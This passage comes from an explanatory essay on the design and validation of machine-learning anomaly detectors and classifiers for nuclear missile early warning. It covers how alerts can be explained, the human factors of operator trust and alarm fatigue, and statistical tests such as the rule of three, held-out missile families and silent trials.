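Engineers can add reasons to either alert, for example by showing how much each feature contributed to the score. If the features are independent, the squared distance D² is a sum with one term per feature. Suppose the launch site is five standard deviations from normal, the timing is three and the brightness is one. They contribute 25, 9 and 1 to D², so the officer can see that the launch site mattered most.

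Correlated features make such a list misleading. In the earlier example, long burns were nearly always bright, and a track with a long but dim burn had a distance of about 8.9, or a D² of 80. Splitting that evenly gives 40 for burn time and 40 for brightness. An officer would conclude that both were extreme, although each was only two standard deviations from average. The track was unusual because of the combination, which a list of single features cannot show.

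Another method shows the officer the most similar past events. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used a version of this for a detector that scores a photograph by its distance from normal photographs. They divided the score among the normal examples, giving example j the share

e^(−γdⱼ) / (e^(−γd₁) + e^(−γd₂) + …)

Here d is the squared distance to each example, and γ controls how much of the score goes to the nearest examples. If γ is 1 and three past launches lie at squared distances of 9, 10 and 11, they receive about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the score. The method then divides each share among the features in which the new case differs from that example.

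For the Pacific launches, the nearest past event might be a submarine test 2,000 km away. An officer could use that more easily than a list of numbers. López García's launch classifier could provide similar examples, since it already finds the 25 training trajectories closest to a new one. The display would also have to show how close the examples are, because even a new kind of event has a nearest neighbor.

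With an autoencoder, engineers can show which part of the signal the network rebuilt badly, but that part is not always the unusual one. Suppose the earlier autoencoder, which keeps only a track's position along the line on which burn time and brightness rise together, receives a track with an average burn time and a brightness four standard deviations above average. The closest point on the line is two standard deviations above average on both, so the rebuilt track is off by two standard deviations on each. The display would therefore flag burn time as strongly as brightness, even though only the brightness is unusual.

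### Detectors that rely on the wrong features

An explanation can also show that a detector gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the same problem in models trained without labels, including anomaly detectors for factory inspection. Their distance-based detector learned from photographs of faultless products, then looked for defects in five kinds of product, such as bottles and pills.

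The detector missed only 4 percent of the defective products in the original test. The researchers then switched to software that shrinks the photographs with better results, smoothing fine detail, and the detector missed 26 percent. It had been relying partly on fine-grained noise across the whole picture, which the new software removed. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

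A simple explanation would probably not have revealed the problem, because when Kauffmann and colleagues mapped the score onto the photographs, most of it fell on the real defects and a smaller part on the background. They identified the cause only after separating coarse detail from fine detail. Blurring the images before they reached the detector then restored almost all of its performance.

This experiment used photographs of products, not infrared data, but warning software also processes images before a detector scores them. An update that smoothed those images could make a detector miss more launches, even if the images looked better to the crew.

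In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had already found such errors in several types of anomaly detector. They attributed the errors more to the structure of the models than to the data, so a larger archive of normal launches might not help. They suggested combining different detectors so that their weaknesses cancel out.

Classifiers can also rely on the wrong features, such as recognizing a simulator by the way its plumes flicker. A design that combines the two approaches could have both problems. In one of the 2024 experiments, a model trained without disease labels treated chest X-rays of COVID patients as similar because they contained similar written annotations. A classifier built on that model gave false positives for 40 percent of the COVID-negative X-rays from one source.

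### Confidence about unfamiliar events

A classifier's probability only compares the categories it was trained on. In the bell-curve example, where normal data have a mean of 0 and simulated attacks a mean of 3, a reading of 10 resembles neither category. Yet the likelihood ratio is about 120 billion to one in favor of an attack, because that reading is even less likely in normal data.

Labelling Rautenbach's cat a "corgi" is the same kind of error. The officer cannot detect such an error from the probability, because it can be 99 percent whether the event closely matches the training data or lies far outside it.

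An anomaly score can show the officer that an event is unlike the simulated attacks, provided it measures distance from them as well as from normal activity. If the alert read "attack, 99.99 percent, but unlike any simulated attack", the officer would have reason to doubt both the label and the percentage, but might still be unsure what to do.

### Recognizing something that almost never happens

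No public experiment appears to have compared these alerts using real warning officers as subjects. The evidence on how people would respond comes mostly from studies of students, nurses, drivers and members of the public.

People often miss things they rarely encounter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 percent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but they did not become measurably worse at telling targets from other things.

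Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 for targets and 0 for harmless items, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Someone who reports everything above 1.25 misses 11 percent of the targets and wrongly reports 11 percent of the harmless items. If the person raises the threshold to 2.15 because targets are rare, false reports fall to under 2 percent, but misses rise to 36 percent, even though the person's eyesight is unchanged. Raising the threshold somewhat is reasonable when targets are rare, but 36 percent may be far too many misses if a miss is much worse than a false report.

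Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices in the analysis. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Warning officers get similar feedback, because they find out within half an hour that no warheads have landed. The size of the effect is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. Most studies also used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 percent of cases, and a nuclear attack is expected to be far rarer than that.

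Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people searching for rare or common targets. If they are right, an alert from either detector would help by regaining the attention of an officer whose mind had wandered, but it would not make the officer more willing to believe the alert. Reluctance to believe alerts is a bigger problem for a detector that learns normal activity than for one that learns simulated attacks, because an anomaly alert leaves the officer to decide whether the event is an attack.

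One remedy is to insert test targets into the work. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one version, 32 participants saw one letter in 80 percent of the test trials and the other in 20 percent. The share of real targets found rose from 68 to 76 percent.

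In another version, with a larger group, some participants saw only one of the letters in the test trials, and they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the smaller group suggested that the test trials had drawn people's attention toward shapes resembling the letter they saw most often.

Exercises might limit a crew in the same way that simulated attacks limit a classifier. If exercises always feature a large salvo from land, officers may become quicker to recognize that but no quicker to recognize three missiles from an unfamiliar patch of ocean. A classifier trained on the same scenarios would then have the same weakness. An anomaly detector might catch such an attack, but its alert would go to a crew that had never practiced for one. Inserting test attacks into live warning data would also be much riskier than doing so at an airport, as was shown in November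 1979, when exercise data caused a false alarm.

The benefits for other kinds of work are uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases was no better than having two people examine each scan.

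### After many false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how safety alarms lose their effect. Designers set the threshold low to avoid missing dangers, so most alarms are false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports estimates that 80 to 99 percent of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a survey in which 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

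The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers responded less when false alarms were common, while others found little difference. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better when it missed a hazard.

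How often a warning officer sees false alarms depends on the level of the alert. If the system gives one false attack alert every ten years on average, an officer who serves for three years has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing one, and would then be inexperienced with attack alerts rather than tired of them. A lower-level notice that something is "unfamiliar" might appear once a day, and the same officer would see more than a thousand of these, probably all harmless.

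Anomaly detection is more prone to alarm fatigue. A notice about a new space rocket may be correct that the rocket is unusual, but to the officer it resembles the clinically insignificant alarms in hospitals. After hundreds of these notices, the officer may come to assume that unusual activity is harmless. A classifier that gives just as many false alarms could also lose the crew's trust, but it can separate space launches from possible attacks. Rules can require crews to evaluate every alert, as they did in 1979 and 1980, but they can't make an officer take an alert seriously after so many harmless ones.

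### Trusting the machine too much

Officers can also believe software when they should not. In 2003, the Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including an organizational habit of relying on the automatic settings. The Patriot had to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, so these were classification errors, made while a person was nominally in charge.

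Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to automated advice. Participants practiced telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. In each of ten more rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

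Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the description of the adviser inspired confidence. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore be riskier than none, but the advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake.

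Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds included in the analysis, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent.

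The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it may have been counted as rejecting advice. The cadets' lower rate of following bad advice is more convincing, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and the study cannot show that military training caused the difference.

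Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But a warning classifier could be "extensively tested" on harmless recordings and simulated attacks without anyone knowing how it would handle a real attack. An officer who heard only that it was well tested might trust its attack label too much.

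Over-reliance is a greater risk with classifiers than with anomaly detectors, because a classifier supplies an answer that the officer can simply accept. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research found more over-reliance on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs encourage people to verify the result independently, so an alert that directed the officer to a second satellite's images might be safer than one with a long list of reasons.

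The absence of an alert from either detector can also mislead an officer. Falcone and colleagues point out that warning software will repeatedly and correctly report "no attack", which may lead users to overestimate its accuracy. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of error, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Access to the raw data

In Falcone and colleagues' story, set in 2028, a sergeant at Buckley is used to checking each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning tools make that data inaccessible. When the tools signal an incoming missile, he cannot tell whether the cause is a real launch, a malfunction, a hacker or a biased algorithm. The story is fictional and is not evidence that the Space Force plans to hide such data, but losing access to it would matter. In June 1980, officers could dismiss the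 false display partly because they had other data to compare it with.

Both kinds of alert are less useful if the raw data is hidden, because the officer needs it to identify the unusual event behind an anomaly alert and to check whether a classifier's label is wrong. An officer who can see only the word "attack" has to accept or reject it on instinct.

The Pentagon has asked for some safeguards against this. The September 2026 call for proposals from its Defense Innovation Unit, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires outputs with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where each piece of data came from). Bidders must also document their algorithms, as well as their training and test data and how they generated it, so that the government can evaluate the software.

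A provenance record might have exposed the false attack of November 1979, if it had labeled the missiles as output from a test program and the label had survived processing. Transparent reasoning could show the officer that a new launch site, rather than a resemblance to an attack, had raised the score. A confidence score is easy to provide but hard to justify for a nuclear attack, because nobody can check how often an alert marked "90 percent" turns out to be real.

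The call does not define transparent reasoning, so a list of feature contributions might qualify despite its faults. It requires the system to store and retrieve several years of data, but does not explicitly require that an officer be able to open the raw sensor data behind an alert. The software must also support automated workflows and send results directly to other machines, which might act on them before any officer reads the reasons.

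Giving officers all the raw data would not work either, because the system has to handle bursts of up to 5 gigabytes a minute, or 15 gigabytes in the three minutes before the first statement of confidence. A more practical design would attach a few seconds of unprocessed images to each alert, along with the sensor's settings and the same scene from another satellite.

Raw images would have helped most in false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, when the error arose after the data left the sensors. They would have helped less in September 1983, when the sensor itself recorded sunlight that looked like missile plumes. An officer who looked at those images might have become more confident in the false alarm.

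## What can be tested before any attack occurs

Skeptics argue that machine-learning detectors should not be used for attack assessment because nobody can validate them, however they were trained. Engineers can train an anomaly detector without examples of attacks, but they still need examples to measure what share of attacks it would catch, just as they do with a classifier.

Paul Scharre, a military-AI specialist at the Center for a New American Security, made the skeptics' case in the *PONI Live Debate*, held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2025. He argued that AI systems are most likely to fail in a crisis or a war, because they adapt badly to anything outside their training data and no training data exist for nuclear war. Engineers can test self-driving cars on the roads where the cars will drive, but he doubted that anyone could make even those cars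 safe without some accidents, which nuclear command cannot tolerate. He said that 80 or 90 percent accuracy would be fine in many fields but not in nuclear command.

Scharre also warned that a good peacetime record could do harm, because crews might learn to trust a detector that then failed in a crisis. On an ordinary day, neither a sound detector nor one that cannot recognize an attack raises an alert, so ten years without an alert is no evidence about which of the two a crew has.

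In an essay for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini imagines a false alarm in 2029, during a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. American warning software reports a barrage of submarine missiles. The software learned from synthetic data and has detected every previous test launch. The officer on duty has no time for further checks, and the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened. Trusting the alarm because of the software's test record is a realistic mistake, since a perfect detection rate gives no information about false alarms.

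Saltini proposes that all nine nuclear-armed states stop putting neural networks into critical nuclear command, control and communications systems until there are robust criteria for using the networks, or until they are much easier to interpret and more reliable. Her precedent is the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in 1992 and led weapons scientists to rely more on simulations and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. Those scientists could check their simulations against more than a thousand earlier explosions, but warning engineers have no earlier attacks to check theirs against.

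Her moratorium applies only to neural networks. It would permit López García's launch classifier and the covariance-scaled distance, which don't use them, although nobody has tried either method on a real attack. Even if networks were easier to interpret, there would still be no real attack to test them on. Governments would still have to decide how much evidence from simulated attacks is enough to lift the moratorium.

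### Two replies to the skeptics

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, spoke against Scharre in the debate. She would allow AI almost everywhere in nuclear command except in authorizing the release of weapons, and Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* confirms that neither speaker wanted a computer to decide on a launch. Her main argument was that every minute software saves in sorting data and calculating flight paths gives the president another minute.

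If software cut the first assessment on Blair's schedule from three minutes to one, and the later steps moved forward with it, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Lewis estimates that the president would have only two or three minutes, which the same saving would nearly double. However, no software can predict the impact point accurately until an intercontinental missile's motors stop, and they burn for roughly three to five minutes. Part of the first three minutes is therefore spent waiting for the motors to stop.

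In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, though she shares Scharre's concern about the lack of crisis data. Scharre welcomes any time saved but asks whether leaders would trust the result, since a president who spent the extra two minutes deciding whether to believe the software would have gained nothing.

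Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less about recognizing objects. Scharre accepted computer vision for identifying and tracking mobile missile launchers, but thought a system to predict surprise attacks would be a terrible idea. Mineiro conceded that training data are limited and said AI becomes less suitable in later stages, when leaders decide how to respond. Attack assessment falls between the tasks they agreed on, and the lack of real examples matters most there.

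The other reply is that the existing rules have not been tested on a real nuclear attack either, so if the lack of one disqualified a detector, it would disqualify the present system too. In the summer of 2016, the Air Force tested a new ground system for the infrared satellites using real events, playbacks of recorded events and simulated sensor data, according to DOT&E. A later test, completed in 2019, again combined real events with simulations.

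Skeptics can answer that fixed rules, despite their gaps, are more predictable than a large neural network. Neither reply shows that a learned detector is good enough for attack assessment, but the second suggests that a reasonable minimum standard is to do better than the present rules on the same tests. There may be time to run those tests, because *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now.

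### How much a clean record proves

Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate on real recordings, but a detection rate only on substitutes, such as simulated attacks or real launches of other kinds. The best possible result of either test is no errors, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much that proves.

Suppose a detector makes an error with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

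(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent after 300 trials without an error. If it were any higher, such a result would occur less than one time in twenty.

The rule applies to False Track Reduction, in which the filter lost no real events. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, but at the usual ratio there would be about 83. With no losses among 83, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/83, or about 3.6 percent. At that rate, the filter could discard two or three real events a year out of 65.

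If the developers had collected 10,000 real tracks, the limit would be 0.03 percent. But the actual limit could be much higher if several of the 83 tracks came from the same salvo, because those tracks would not be independent. If the 83 tracks came from only 20 launches, and the filter always kept or discarded all the tracks from one launch together, there would be only 20 independent trials and the limit would be about 14 percent. The limit also holds only if the filter was not trained on the test tracks, and only for future missiles that resemble those in the test.

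False alarm rates are even harder to test because the acceptable rate is so low. Suppose again that a government accepts one false attack alert every ten years, or about 1.3 per million events. By the rule of three, showing that a detector meets this standard takes about 2.3 million harmless events without a false alarm, which is 30 years of logs at 78,000 events a year.

| Recordings without a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still possible |
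|---|---|
| 80 days | 14 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 30 years | 1 every 10 years |

The conformal method needed only ten years of recordings for the same target, but its guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while the 30-year test applies to one particular detector.

A detector would also have to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that averaged a false alert every ten years would get through 30 years of logs without a false alert only 5 percent of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a detector would have to average about one false alert every 43 years.

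No such log exists for the present satellites, since the first of the newer geosynchronous ones was launched in 2011. Combining logs from several satellites would help only a little, because satellites that observe the same fires and rockets do not provide independent trials.

Another idea is to generate artificial background. According to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, physicists on the ATLAS experiment trained a generative model on a small random sample of their data and used it to produce mock recordings without a signal. With these they found a bias in their search that other checks had not fully revealed. A warning team could look for similar faults this way, but artificial data could not replace 30 years of logs because, according to the same review, generative models tend to underestimate the tails of a distribution. Those tails contain the rare reflections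 and unusual fires that cause false attack alerts.

### Choosing the test attacks

According to the physicists' review, any search for unknown signals must not report false discoveries more often than its stated rate, and it must find some example signals of realistic strength. Physicists choose varied examples, partly to learn which kinds of signal the search misses.

The same two requirements could apply to a warning detector. A detector that failed the second, by missing the attacks its own developers expected, would be unfit for use, but one that passed might still miss a real attack.

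The mix of test attacks can determine which approach has the higher average detection rate. In the bell-curve example with one feature, where the classifier missed almost all of the opposite attacks, the classifier has a higher average than the anomaly detector only if more than 83 percent of the test attacks are of the expected kind. In the example with 20 features, where the unexpected attacks shifted a different feature, the threshold is only about 9 percent. A single average would mostly reflect the tester's opinion about how an enemy would fight, so testers should report the results for each kind of attack separately.

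The review also recommends comparing a detector with two other methods. A classifier trained on the same signals used in the test gives a rough upper limit on performance, and a simple search without an anomaly score gives the minimum to beat. When the CMS experiment at CERN did this for about 20 example signals, anomaly detection made the search up to six times as sensitive as the simple one, but brought no improvement for several signals. It was generally at least a factor of two worse than the specially trained classifiers.

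A learned missile-warning system would at least have to outperform the present rules. The Pentagon's call for proposals already favors bidders who can show gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, according to DIU.

### Hiding a missile family

One test is to remove every recording of a missile family, and every simulation based on it, from the training data and then see whether the detectors notice that family. The anomaly detector's data must exclude the family too, because any missile left in the archive would count as normal. Engineers would then train both detectors and a combined design, set the thresholds so that all three have the same false-alarm rate on real recordings, and test them on the missing family.

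The test has to leave a whole missile family out of training, because the particle search by Cheng and colleagues performed almost as well when only one mass was left out. Removing only the 8,000 km version of a missile and keeping the 7,000 and 9,000 km versions would be a similarly easy test.

Engineers would repeat the test for each family in turn, so each family counts as one trial, however many tracks it contains. If a detector caught all ten hidden families, it could still have up to a 26 percent chance of missing the next one. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) It also assumes that the next family is like a random draw from the same group, and an enemy has no reason to design a new weapon to fit that assumption.

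An advantage of this test is that it can use real launches. Physicists do something similar when they check whether an anomaly search can rediscover a known particle, such as the top quark, in real data. A warning team could train its detectors only on recordings from before April 2024, then test them on recordings of Iran's strike that month. This would show whether the detectors can detect a real salvo of a size absent from their training data, but not whether they can recognize an intercontinental attack.

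### Attacks from a separate team

Developers can withhold missile families from the software, but they still know about those families and may tune their method to them, which would make it do worse on anything else. The physicists' review therefore suggests an additional test with signals that an outside party chooses and keeps secret until the search is final.

For missile warning, a team separate from the developers would write its own war plans, simulate the attacks with its own software, and insert them into real background recordings. It would also insert simulated harmless launches, so that a detector could not score well just by recognizing simulated data. The developers would hand over a finished detector and receive only the scores. Each set of attacks could be used for only one test, because the developers could tune the next version to the results.

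Testers can run as many simulated attacks as they need. If a detector caught all 3,000 attacks simulated by one team, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 0.1 percent for attacks that team might invent. The government could hire a second team to learn how much the result depends on who designs the attacks. If the detector caught 95 percent of one team's attacks and 60 percent of the other's, the difference would suggest that neither figure was a safe estimate for a real enemy's attacks.

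The Pentagon's call favors bidders who can generate synthetic data and have validated their models on representative test cases, but it doesn't specify who should build those cases. A bidder who simulated both the training attacks and the test attacks would mostly be testing whether the software had learned the bidder's assumptions. Bidders also have to demonstrate their software in an unclassified environment, so the most realistic tests, with classified recordings of foreign missiles, would have to come later.

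Simulated attacks can test the crew as well as the software. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes operational tests of the Patriot air-defense system in which testers fed simulated targets into live batteries with their operators, and combined missile attacks with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. A similar test for missile warning could compare officers who receive anomaly alerts, classifier alerts or neither. The test should include some wrong alerts, because experiments have found that people sometimes follow incorrect advice from a machine. To avoid repeating the November 1979 false alarm, it should run on equipment with no connection to the live warning system.

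### Running silently beside the present system

Engineers can also run new detectors on live data without showing their alerts to the crew. In a similar test in 2016, the new ground system ran on trial while the old one continued to operate. In a silent trial, an anomaly detector and a classifier would score every event that the present system examined. The crew would not see the results, so months without a false alarm could not lead them to trust the detectors too much.

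The formal part of the 2016 test lasted 80 days, and a period that long without a false attack alert would only rule out a rate above 14 a year. The rate of lower-level alerts is much easier to measure. If a detector marked about one event a day as "unfamiliar", engineers would have around 80 cases and could estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent. They could also look up what each event turned out to be and see which harmless events set off one detector but not the other.

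Each update makes this evidence out of date. The Pentagon's call lists automated retraining as an advantage, but a retrained model is a new detector, and its silent trial has to start again. Engineers can replay old logs through each new version within days, but the silent trial still takes months. For software that keeps adjusting itself, they would have to test the whole retraining procedure, as physicists do when a search learns from the data it examines.

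### Replaying past crises

Peacetime logs cannot show how a detector behaves in a crisis. The closest real data come from past conflicts. The 2016 test included playbacks of recorded events, and engineers could replay recordings from the Iranian wars of 2025 and 2026 in the same way. The detector would have to receive the data in their original order, with a baseline built only from earlier recordings. Engineers could also remove some inputs to imitate jamming or damaged radars.

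Researchers could then compare how often an anomaly detector and a classifier falsely flagged the regional salvos as an attack on North America. But the June 2025 war lasted only 12 days, so a detector that raised no false alerts during it could still have a wartime false-alert rate as high as one every four days.

DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* recommends statistical methods that combine data from several independent test events. There are too few wars for this to help much. Days within one war have a lot in common, so it may be more realistic to count each war as a single trial. A detector that gave no false alerts in replays of three wars could still have up to a 63 percent chance of giving one in the next war.

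A detector could be tested on the sensor data behind the 147 threat calls of 1979 and early 1980, if the data survive and modern software can read them. Even if the detector handled every call correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 2 percent, or about two errors a year at the rate of calls in that period.

None of these replays would involve a crisis in which both sides were preparing for nuclear war. Messmer expects software trained on other crises to be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Testing a detector only on conventional wars could fail to reveal that fault.
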